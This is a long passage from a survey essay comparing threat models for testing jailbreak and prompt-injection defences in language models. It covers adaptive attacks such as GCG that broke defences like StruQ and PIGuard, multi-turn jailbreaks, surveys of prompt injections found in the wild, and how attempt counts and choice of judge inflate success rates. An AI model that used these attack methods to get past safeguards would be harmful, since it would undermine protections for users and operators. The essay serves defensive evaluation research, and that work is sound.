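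| Defence | GCG, as first reported | GCG with varied tasks | GCG with varied tasks, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

Most of the increase came before anyone had adapted the attack. Other details of the set-up may have differed too, but broadening the goal seems to have contributed more to the increase than adapting the attack did. Adaptation did not always help, either, as the best hand-written attack did slightly worse after Jia and colleagues tailored it to SecAlign.

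Some defences failed against attacks that had not been adapted to them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to prioritise some instructions over others, a method called Instruction Hierarchy, but the unmodified hand-written attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. Attention Tracker, a detector, missed none of the attacks on one benchmark and 69% on the other. Adaptive attacks raised these shares to as much as 96% and 100%. The 2024 version of PromptGuard caught every attack but flagged 89% of the harmless inputs on one benchmark. A detector that flags nearly everything will do well against any attacker, so a low attack success rate means little without the false alarm rate.

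### Failing a weak test and passing one

These results share a simple logic. When developers call a defence secure, they mean that no attack within the threat model succeeds often. Let *T* be the attacks in a test and *A* all the attacks open to the attacker. Since *T* is part of *A*,

highest success rate in *T* ≤ highest success rate in *A*.

A test therefore gives a lower limit on how badly a defence can fail. A high attack success rate counts against the defence even if the attacker was weak, but if the measured rate is low, the true rate could be anywhere above it. A low rate is more reassuring if a poor defence would have failed the same test. The supplied AgentDojo message is an extreme example of a test that doesn't meet this condition, because GPT-5 Mini passes it even with no defence.

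The same reasoning applies to adaptive attacks that fail. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, but the attack program received no signal it could use to improve. They left the attempt out of their security results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". More generally, Nasr and colleagues write that any such experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

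A weak attacker is useful when researchers expect the defence to fail. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six jailbreak defences on six open models in August 2026. Five of the defences screen or alter a single message, and the sixth monitors a conversation. Their attacker has black-box access, does not know which defence is in place and does not adapt to it. For the single-message tests, they used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. They defend this choice by arguing that a defence that fails against off-the-shelf attacks "cannot appeal to adaptive robustness as an excuse".

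For each defence, Pratap and colleagues identified an assumption about what attacks look like and predicted how the defence would fail if the assumption was wrong. Erase-and-Check, for instance, deletes text from the end of a message and checks what remains, on the assumption that the attack is at the end. The audit's prompts spread the attack throughout the message, so the researchers predicted that deleting more text would make no difference. The average attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted a tenth, three tenths or half of the message.

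With no defence, the prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time on average. With the five single-message defences, the average ranged from 10.66% to 16.00%, and these differences are too small to show that any of the five helps or harms in general. Success on one model, Gemma, rose from 0% to 5% behind a filter. A filter can only block messages, so the rise was presumably due to chance in the model's answers or in the judging. A defence called Self-Denoised Smoothing had a larger effect on Granite, the most vulnerable model, halving the success rate from 56% to 28%. On Phi-4, the other vulnerable model, the rate rose from 24% to 36% under the same defence, but the change was not statistically significant.

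The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so Pratap and colleagues could not test whether a defence helped those models with these prompts. The refusals were also a poor guide to how the models would respond to other attacks. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the four, but when the researchers spread harmful requests over several turns of conversation, 75.7% of the attacks on it succeeded, even with the conversation monitor running.

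A failure in a weak test still needs interpretation. The filter in the audit looks for statistically unusual text, and it flagged none of the fluent prompts. Its developers had already said that it would miss prompts written by people, so this result confirms a known limit and does not refute their claim. The published description of the conversation monitor left out the rule for deciding when to stop a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own. The monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, but that rule could have caused some of the misses.

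### Objections

Critics can object that an attacker with unlimited resources will make every defence look useless. Nasr and colleagues do assume the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

In practice, Nasr and colleagues' automated search needed far less than unlimited resources. Where it succeeded on the AgentDojo cases, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence, compared with roughly 256,000 queries for GCG. Some defences slowed the search more than others. On Gemini, the median was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues treat a defence as either broken or not, which overlooks this difference.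 Some users would care about it, although PIGuard also stopped the assistant from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

Strong attackers do not defeat every defence, either. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the assistant's actions before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they selected. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make an assistant less useful. Still, their finding that all 12 defences fell does not cover a type that was likely to do better. In a small test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a single hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules.

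The objection that adaptive tests are expensive and depend on the tester's skill is harder to answer. Few academic groups can offer $20,000 in prizes or call on staff from three leading AI companies. Less powerful attackers also succeed less often. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates of 71%, 95% and 96% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while He and colleagues reached at most 50.0% against the same defenses. The two teams used different models, so skill and budget may account for only part of the gap.

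Data Sentinel shows that even researchers committed to adaptive testing can miss an attack. Five of the six people who wrote *A Critical Evaluation* had also built this detector. They found almost no failures when they tested it adaptively, but another team then got past it in every case. Jia and colleagues ask researchers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to a new defence, but when an attempt fails, readers can't easily tell how hard the researchers tried.

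Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, prefer to automate the attacks. They value the 2025 study as a worst-case test but object that attacks made with human help are "neither reproducible nor scalable". Their cheaper automated attacker raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini from 0% to 28.0%. This shows that the static score was misleading, though the new rate may well understate what a more determined attacker could do.

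A standard adaptive attack could also become a borrowed one. Nasr and colleagues say researchers should not treat their automated attacks as a target for new defences, because surviving them is necessary for robustness but does not prove it. If later papers run the same search at its default settings and build defences to survive it, they will again have inherited an attacker, though a stronger one.

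The last objection is that the new success rates cannot rank the defences, and Nasr and colleagues agree. They tested RPO on harmful requests, StruQ on whether the model printed a chosen word, and Data Sentinel on how accurately the model performed the wrong task, so a 98% success rate means something different in each test. The AgentDojo results look more comparable because seven defences faced the same cases and the same kind of search, but the search ran only once per case and its results varied a good deal between runs.

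The study's argument doesn't require ranking the defences. Showing that an attacker within the threat model often succeeds is enough to refute a claim of near-zero attack success, and the study did this for all 12 defences. But a developer choosing between PIGuard and MELON needs to know which one fails less often against comparable attackers without reducing usefulness too much, and the study was not designed to answer that.

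## The view that borrowed attackers are unrealistic

A developer can know that a strong attacker defeats a defence every time and still know little about real attackers. Critics call research attackers unrealistic for two reasons. An inherited threat model may give the attacker access that outsiders rarely get, such as full knowledge of the model or thousands of attempts without penalty. It may also rule out the easy routes that a real attacker would try first. If either is true, running a stronger attack under the same assumptions only gives a more precise result about an unrealistic attacker.

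*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) illustrates this with research in which an attacker alters a medical scan so that a classifier gives a false diagnosis. Someone with enough access to alter the scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record, and a classifier that resisted altered scans would not prevent that.

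### Research papers and deployed systems

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. In 80% of the papers, the experiments used benchmarks, and only 20% tested real systems. Economics was never mentioned in 27%.

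These counts mostly describe what researchers tested, so they can't show by themselves that the attackers were unrealistic. The papers also predate research on jailbreaks. The review's findings on terminology are more relevant to inheritance. The "white-box" attacker had the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper used "gray-box" for much the same attacker as the second. A researcher who takes the label from an earlier paper may therefore adopt a different attacker than intended.

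Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked in industry, compared this research with deployed systems. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first checks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth contains the content classifiers that researchers usually attack. An attacker who sent a classifier thousands of queries in a short time would probably be stopped at the first layer and would not know which layer had stopped them.

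The second case study concerns a company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers looked through about half of them until they had found 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The tricks were simple: blurred or cropped logos, restyled company names, or no logo at all. Nothing suggested that the attackers had computed gradients, which means using a model's internals to calculate which changes to an input will best fool it.

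The researchers admit that they can't prove how any particular page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It excludes pages that evaded the detector completely, so it is poorly suited to finding the most skilled attackers.

Their third case study shows how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two experts, used the fewest queries (320) but finished on the last of the 42 days. One person working alone took third place with 608 queries in 12 days. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human work. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their effort, but the query count clearly leaves out much of the work behind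 the attack.

### What outsiders can do to a deployed model

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners what access they gave to outsiders and compared the answers with what attack papers assume. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked with AI, mostly in Europe and North America. The 43 questions covered their companies and projects, including who could see or change the training data, the model, and its inputs and outputs.

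All six types of attack studied were possible in some of the companies, but the papers often assumed that attackers could do more than most of the companies would allow. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack on a finished model, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box one. In 13 of 16 papers on corrupting training data, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

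The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that black-box attacks needed in 11 papers. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents who allowed this many | Papers whose attack needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
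| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

Most papers use query counts in the range that respondents reported least often, apart from the very highest range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries can also run on any system that allows more, so this mismatch matters less than it seems to. About 24% of respondents had such a system, and about 29% allowed at least 100 queries. Reducing an attack's needs from 1,000 queries to 100 would expose few additional systems. Reducing them to a handful could expose another 15.5%, which supports the researchers' advice to study attacks that need fewer than 100.

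The survey is weaker evidence about language models. It relied on respondents' reports about their own systems and excluded people who worked only with a product such as ChatGPT. A public chatbot gives every user black-box access by design, so jailbreak research can safely assume it. In prompt injection, a stranger who emails somebody else's assistant may never see how the assistant responds. This resembles the setup reported by the 7.4% of respondents who let outsiders submit inputs but not see outputs. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition could watch the assistant and revise their text, which such a stranger could not do without building a copy of the assistant.

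### Pricing attacks and defending whole systems

Apruzzese and colleagues propose two changes to threat models. The first is to describe what the attacker knows about, and can do to, every component of a system. For malware, that includes whether the attacker can change a working program and not only the numbers given to a classifier. The second is to include costs. Researchers would estimate how likely an attack is by comparing its likely benefit to the attacker with its cost, then combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. A defence is worth building if it costs less than the risk it removes. Apruzzese and colleagues want these estimates to include human time and expertise, which papers often leave out even when they measure computing costs.

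Raff and colleagues turn similar reasoning into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

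*z* < *A* × *p*.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

That conclusion depends heavily on what a successful attack costs. If *c* is the number of times more expensive an error under attack is than an ordinary error, their full equation gives

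*z* < *cpA* / (1 − *p* + *cp*).

With *c* = 100 and the same accuracy and attack rate, the company could give up almost 48 points and still benefit. Anyone who applies the formula to a language model has to estimate both how often people attack it and how much harm a successful attack does, and the answer can range from one extreme to the other depending on those estimates.

Raff and colleagues also identify cases where robust models are necessary. Antivirus software is one, because anyone can buy a copy and take it apart. By the same reasoning, white-box access is a realistic assumption for language models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

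Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that generous assumptions persist because conferences keep accepting papers that make them, which leads researchers to regard them as reasonable. Reviewers meanwhile expect a defence to protect an isolated model almost perfectly, against future attacks as well as present ones. Eykholt and colleagues examine in detail a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who hides improper access to patient records from an automated detector. The employee has white-box access to the detector, although the hospital's IT staff would normally run it. Even with partial knowledge of the access records, the attacker would know about 24,700 requests from a single week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would have seen 140 in that week. Eykholt and colleagues chose this telling example themselves, so it can't show how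 many papers share the fault.

They also tested a defence that monitors queries without making the model itself any safer. They added a detector that remembers the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one closely matches any of them, because attacks on image classifiers usually send many nearly identical queries. On a model trained to resist such attacks, the detector reduced a white-box attack's successes from 100 out of 100 trials to 7, and a black-box attack's from 100 to 13. An attacker who put enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones could still succeed almost every time, but this takes longer, may cost money, and requires a good guess about how far back the detector looks.

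### Jailbreak papers as a contest

Javier Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for years. He thinks the first jailbreak papers were valuable because they showed that refusals are easy to get around and that attacks can be automated. In his view, too many later papers raise the attack success rate by a few points on a model already known to be vulnerable, often with another fictional scenario.

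Rando would still accept papers that break a model or defence whose developers claim it is robust, reveal a new kind of vulnerability, or study threats that arise with new products, such as agents and models that take images. He would not accept a paper that slightly varies an attack to get around a patch for it, since everybody knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He cites buffer overflows, a common software flaw, as a precedent. After an early paper explained how to exploit them, the influential work introduced new kinds of exploit or new defences, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers on variants of the original exploit.

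As evidence, Rando points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. If the improvements had mattered, researchers would presumably have adopted them. But inertia could explain this equally well. Researchers might keep using GCG because everyone else does, even if a successor were clearly better.

He reports that some colleagues think researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. He agrees, but thinks essays like his encourage reflection. Colleagues also argue that incremental papers may bring people into the field and build knowledge that leads to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this too, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems.

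The third objection is that systems are becoming harder to break. Rando attributes most of this progress to closed products with many components. He thinks this protection matters for users, but says worst-case robustness remains unsolved and closed systems make it harder to study. Apruzzese, Eykholt and their colleagues, by contrast, want researchers to count those components as part of the defence. Like them, Rando is impatient with routine attack papers, but his standard for success is closer to that of Nasr and colleagues.

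### Limiting attackers to likely text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to build a more restrictive attacker into the test itself. Automated attacks such as GCG often produce gibberish, so they limited how unlikely an attacker's text may be. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. From these counts they estimated *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*ₙ₋₁), the chance that token *w*ₙ follows the token before it. For each run of eight tokens they then calculated

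perplexity = [1/*P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × 1/*P*(*w*₃ | *w*₂) × … × 1/*P*(*w*₈ | *w*₇)]^(1/7).

In every run of the attacker's text, the geometric average probability of the seven pairs must be at least about 1 in 38,000, which keeps perplexity below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this lenient limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. They also assumed that the model has safety instructions from its operator, and they recorded how much computing power each attack used. The attacker may have white-box access, though only GCG needs it.

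The limit stopped nearly all the text that GCG and a random-search attack called PRS produced before they were adapted to it. The researchers then adapted five attacks to the limit and ran them on ten models with 300 requests from HarmBench. PRS, the strongest, succeeded 82% of the time on average, down from 89% without the limit. GCG fell from 28% to 24%, and PAIR, which already writes ordinary prose, stayed at 13%.

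An earlier version, titled *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, was much more reassuring. Its abstract reported that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed 40% against models trained for safety, and Boreiko and colleagues inferred that chatbots in realistic use were less vulnerable than people had believed. In the later paper, whose title omits the word "realistic", they write that their first adaptations of PRS were weaker and that they settled on a better one after talking to its inventors. The models tested may also have differed, but at least part of the apparent safety probably came from the weaker attacks.

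A real attacker has to write statistically likely text only if something checks for it. No human other than the attacker needs to see a jailbreak message, so there is nobody to deceive with natural prose. Some operators may use a filter, and Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends one. But when they translated the HarmBench requests, their filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions, 51.7% of the Czech and 37.7% of the French, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. A company with customers around the world could hardly use the filter in this form.

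The rule also barely restricts people who write their own jailbreaks, since their text is usually fluent. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, a filter of this general kind flagged none of the jailbreak prompts. Limiting text likelihood is therefore a reasonable way to compare automated attacks under one rule. It represents one defence that some attackers will meet, and we can learn little from it about attackers in general.

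### What attackers of language models do

Evidence about real prompt injections became much better in 2026. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two services that scan the internet. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common template was only a request for random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation.

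Many of these "attackers" are thus website owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone, a goal unlike the theft and fraud in AgentDojo. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so they did not need to look natural to human readers. In the researchers' 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

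Google's security researchers reported similar findings in April 2026. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data, but these were crude, and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that others had published in 2025. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* (2026), the security company Forcepoint found more harmful live injections, which were intended to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal the keys that give access to online services.

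Both large searches can miss skilled attackers. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases compiled from earlier research and reports, with variations, and Google likewise searched for known patterns. The search for real attackers has therefore relied partly on the literature's existing assumptions about them, and both searches would have missed an attacker who used unfamiliar wording. They also drew on the same public archive of web pages, which leaves out most social media, and neither could detect injections in private emails or documents.

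There is far less evidence about people who jailbreak models in order to do harm. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, writes that malicious actors prefer the path of least resistance and points to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. This is plausible for open models, because somebody who has the weights, as GCG requires, can try to train the refusals away instead of searching for a text that gets around them. But this is a general observation, not a count of what attackers do, so it doesn't show how common either method is.

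### The worst-case reply

Researchers who prefer strong attackers can answer that attackers' present behaviour is a poor guide to the future. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents of their own to lower their costs. The increase covers only three months and started from a small number, but it suggests that an estimate of attackers' costs can go out of date quickly.

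Research also makes attacks easier, because once somebody has released code for an attack, others can run it without the skill needed to invent it. An attack that is difficult when researchers first demonstrate it may therefore be easy a year later. A developer can then update a hosted system, but can't recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

Keeping a defence secret offers limited protection. On one model, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually broke the MELON defence even without information about it. Access restrictions can also change. Grosse and colleagues point out that a query limit is easy to add, but warn that security assessments should not rely on changeable settings.

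Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They write that researchers may properly assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and that companies, which have limited budgets, may reasonably deal with more common threats first. They disagree with Nasr and colleagues mainly about which defences are useful. Apruzzese and colleagues defend research on protection against attackers with limited knowledge, even if a better-informed attacker could get through. Nasr and colleagues count MELON as broken, but by Apruzzese and colleagues' standard it may be worth having, since it made successful submissions much rarer in the competition.

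The two sides also differ on which protections a test may leave out. An attacker with free, unmonitored access to a model does not risk setting off an alarm or having an account blocked, but Eykholt and colleagues regard these protections as an essential part of security. A test can include them and still assume a strong attacker. Eykholt and colleagues let their attacker adapt to the monitoring, and found that a patient enough attacker could defeat it.

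Attacks can be both strong and realistic in other ways too. The competition's participants beat every challenge without knowing which defence they faced, and GCG did much better against StruQ when Jia and colleagues gave the attacker more varied goals. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a study of FlowLens, a network-monitoring system. The study began with attackers who did not know the system existed, then gave them more knowledge and power. If researchers report results for each level of attacker, along with how many attempts each success took, companies can use them whether they expect casual or determined attackers.

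A team that can run only one kind of test should choose it based on the claim it wants to make. If the claim is that a defence is secure, the team needs to test against the strongest attacker its threat model allows. Recommending the defence as worth its drawbacks requires evidence about the attackers that users are likely to face, and there is still very little such evidence for jailbreaks.

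## The view that research needs a shared attacker

If a team wants to claim only that its defence works better than an earlier one, it has to test both against the same attacker, but that attacker doesn't have to be the strongest possible or the most typical. Researchers who make this argument want threat models to be copied more faithfully from paper to paper, because papers that seem to share an attacker often differ in the requests, the number of attempts or the judge.

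### The case for common tests

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier tests varied too much for anyone to rank the attacks, and Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench so that others could repeat a test exactly. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute exaggerated claims to the lack of a standard test. Many jailbreak papers reported success rates near 100%, but existing scoring methods gave much higher figures than human readers did. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it agrees to help and then answers badly.

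*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives several other reasons why results from different papers are hard to compare. The usual collections hold between 100 and 500 requests, and researchers often run only some of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 requests out of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a gain of a few points could easily be luck. A team that runs 50 requests instead of 500 also saves money, but anyone who wants to compare a new method with theirs must rerun every baseline on the same 50.

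Small details of the set-up matter too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several configurations that a careful researcher might choose, varying things like the model's numerical precision and the hidden formatting around each message. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, which gives the model its standing instructions.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want common leaderboards and test frameworks. They would have reviewers discourage attacks that have no public code or that lie outside established frameworks, and they would test each new defence on a broad, well-documented set of attacks instead of only the latest one. This would turn much of today's informal borrowing into a rule. (Four people worked on both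 this paper and the one by Beyer and colleagues, so the two are not independent.)

In earlier research on image classifiers, outsiders exposed many weak defences by attacking them again. Schwinn and colleagues expect this to happen less often with language models, because the attacks need so much computing power and skill. They argue for a shared attacker partly because the first test has to be easy to check if few defences get a second. Nasr and colleagues published a retest of 12 defences eight months later, which shows that outsiders can still do this work, but most of that team worked at three of the largest AI companies.

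Schwinn and colleagues also recommend simpler goals for the attacker. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect without anyone having to judge what counts as harmful. Or they could train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one particular input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so any attack that failed to extract the key must be weak. With an ordinary model, the same failure could mean either a weak attack or a strong defence.

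A simple goal can also mislead. Against StruQ, GCG rarely made the model print one fixed word, but it usually succeeded once Jia and colleagues varied the attacker's tasks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk, noting that image classifiers built to withstand small, mathematically limited changes can fail when someone merely alters the colours. They add that people have found simple rewordings that defeat most leading language models, which automated attacks had missed. They present their narrow tests as an addition to research on real threats.

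Beyer and colleagues present the opposing view in their own paper. Small sets of requests let groups with little money test ideas quickly, and 50 requests are enough if an attack works far better than its rivals. Automated judges make mistakes, but nobody has another practical way to score thousands of responses. Research on image generation also advanced rapidly even though its usual metrics were biased and often disagreed with human judgment.

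These are good reasons to tolerate rough tests in exploratory work. The comparison with image generation is less convincing, because anyone can see whether pictures are getting better. Users of a defence can't see that it is weak until somebody attacks it, so they depend much more on the test.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, released a large common test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe an attacker with black-box access who sends a single text prompt and sees the response. The attacker controls nothing else and can't revise the prompt after a refusal.

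The benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, images, tool-using agents, attempts to extract the system message, tampering with training data and any attack that needs access to a model's internals. Maple and colleagues explain that these attacks require different access assumptions and scoring methods, and they describe these as the limits of a first full release. They also left out closed models, because some providers' terms may forbid such tests and because MLCommons wanted to control who kept copies of its prompts.

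They chose 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, from about 12,000 that MLCommons had published. They dropped a twelfth category, specialised advice, because the underlying safety standard requires only a disclaimer there, and a person who uses a jailbreak would ignore it. They took their 12 attacks from published research and practitioners. Where an attack had several settings, they picked those that worked best on three models used for development.

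Each of eight open models received every request in plain form and in one or more versions disguised by an attack. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the plain and disguised results the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with attacks. These figures exclude one attack that the judge could not score properly. For violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Models gave many unsafe responses without any attack, so a reader who saw only the attack results might have blamed the attacks for all of the unsafe responses.

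Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave responses that the judge misclassified.

An earlier release reported an average gap of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller new figure does not show that models have become safer. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two releases. Scores from a shared test can therefore be compared within one release, but the test's organisers must either keep it fixed while models and attacks change or stop comparing new scores with older ones.

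Benchmark designers must also choose between openness and protection against cheating. JailbreakBench publishes its prompts and stored attacks. Maple and colleagues object that developers can train a model on published prompts, or tune it to satisfy a published judge, and so raise its score without making it safer. They keep their attacks, disguised prompts and judge configuration secret, and show them only to authorised reviewers. Other researchers can compare the published grades, but they can't run the same attacker against their own defence, which they need to do for most academic papers.

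### From tight limits to loose ones

Luo and Han (2026) defend the use of such a narrow attacker in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which tests 19 attacks and 15 defences, also with an attacker who has black-box access and sends one message at a time. They argue that techniques that work under these restrictions remain usable when the restrictions are lifted. This is sound as far as it goes. An attacker who can hold a long conversation or inspect the model can ignore those advantages and send a single message, so any weakness found under the restrictions remains without them.

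The argument for a shared attacker doesn't work for strengths, because a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-message jailbreak, but most attacks that took several turns succeeded. Rankings of defences don't reliably carry over either, since the defence that does best against single messages may do worst against conversations.

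This view also assumes that attackers differ only in how much they can do, but their positions can differ too. A stranger who plants text in an email, for example, can't choose what the user asks the assistant. A jailbreak that works when a user types it into a chatbot could fail when a stranger hides it in a document, so a jailbreak benchmark is little help in estimating the risk of prompt injection.

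### Attempts and judges

A success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose that a test has *n* harmful requests, that the attacker gets up to *K* responses to each, and that a judge *J* labels every response a success or a failure. Nguyen and colleagues define the usual attack success rate as

ASR(*J*, *K*) = (number of requests with at least one response that *J* labels a success) / *n*.

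If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, in 90 attempts and about 98% in 400. The extra attempts raise the reported success rate without any improvement in the attack.

Papers also count successes differently. Luo and Han distinguish three measures: the average over all attempts, the share of requests on which any attempt works, and the share on which any of several versions of an attack works. If one attempt in ten succeeds on a request, the average for that request is 10%, but the any-attempt rule gives 100%. Luo and Han avoid part of this problem by giving every attack in a group the same number of queries, so an attack with more versions repeats each one fewer times.

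They also sent 100 JailbreakBench requests, without any jailbreak, under each of their limits. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one response counted as a success.

| Attempts per request | Average of six models | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.7% | 58% | 7% |
| 15 | 30.0% | 83% | 7% |
| 36 | 34.3% | 94% | 8% |
| 80 | 36.8% | 98% | 11% |

Repeating requests was nearly enough to break Vicuna but had little effect on GPT-4o. The attack success rate on GPT-4o was 7% after five attempts and only 11% after 80. If all 100 requests had the same chance of success, the rate after 80 attempts would have been about 69%. Evidently, some requests succeed fairly often and most almost never do. The formula behind the 69% estimate is reliable for a single request with a known chance of success, but researchers can't use it to convert a benchmark score from one number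 of attempts to another.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much these choices affect comparisons between attacks. They ran eight attacks on the same three models and 50 requests, and judged the responses with the phrase list, a trained classifier and Qwen3, which followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The attack that scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another was one of the eight. It translates each request into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The table shows results for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

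| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks when the phrase list was the judge and last when Qwen3 was. The classifier scored that attack much higher than Qwen3 did and DeepInception much lower, so the judges differ in more than strictness. Qwen3 may not be neutral, since it wrote the persuasive prompts that it later scored so highly. Nguyen and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human labels.

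They then varied the number and arrangement of each attack's attempts on one model, Vicuna. In the main test, DeepInception got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request got up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

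The follow-up gave the rewriting attack fewer responses and one starting point instead of five, which limits the wordings it can explore. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the set-up, but because both changed at once, it doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran the complete experiment only once.

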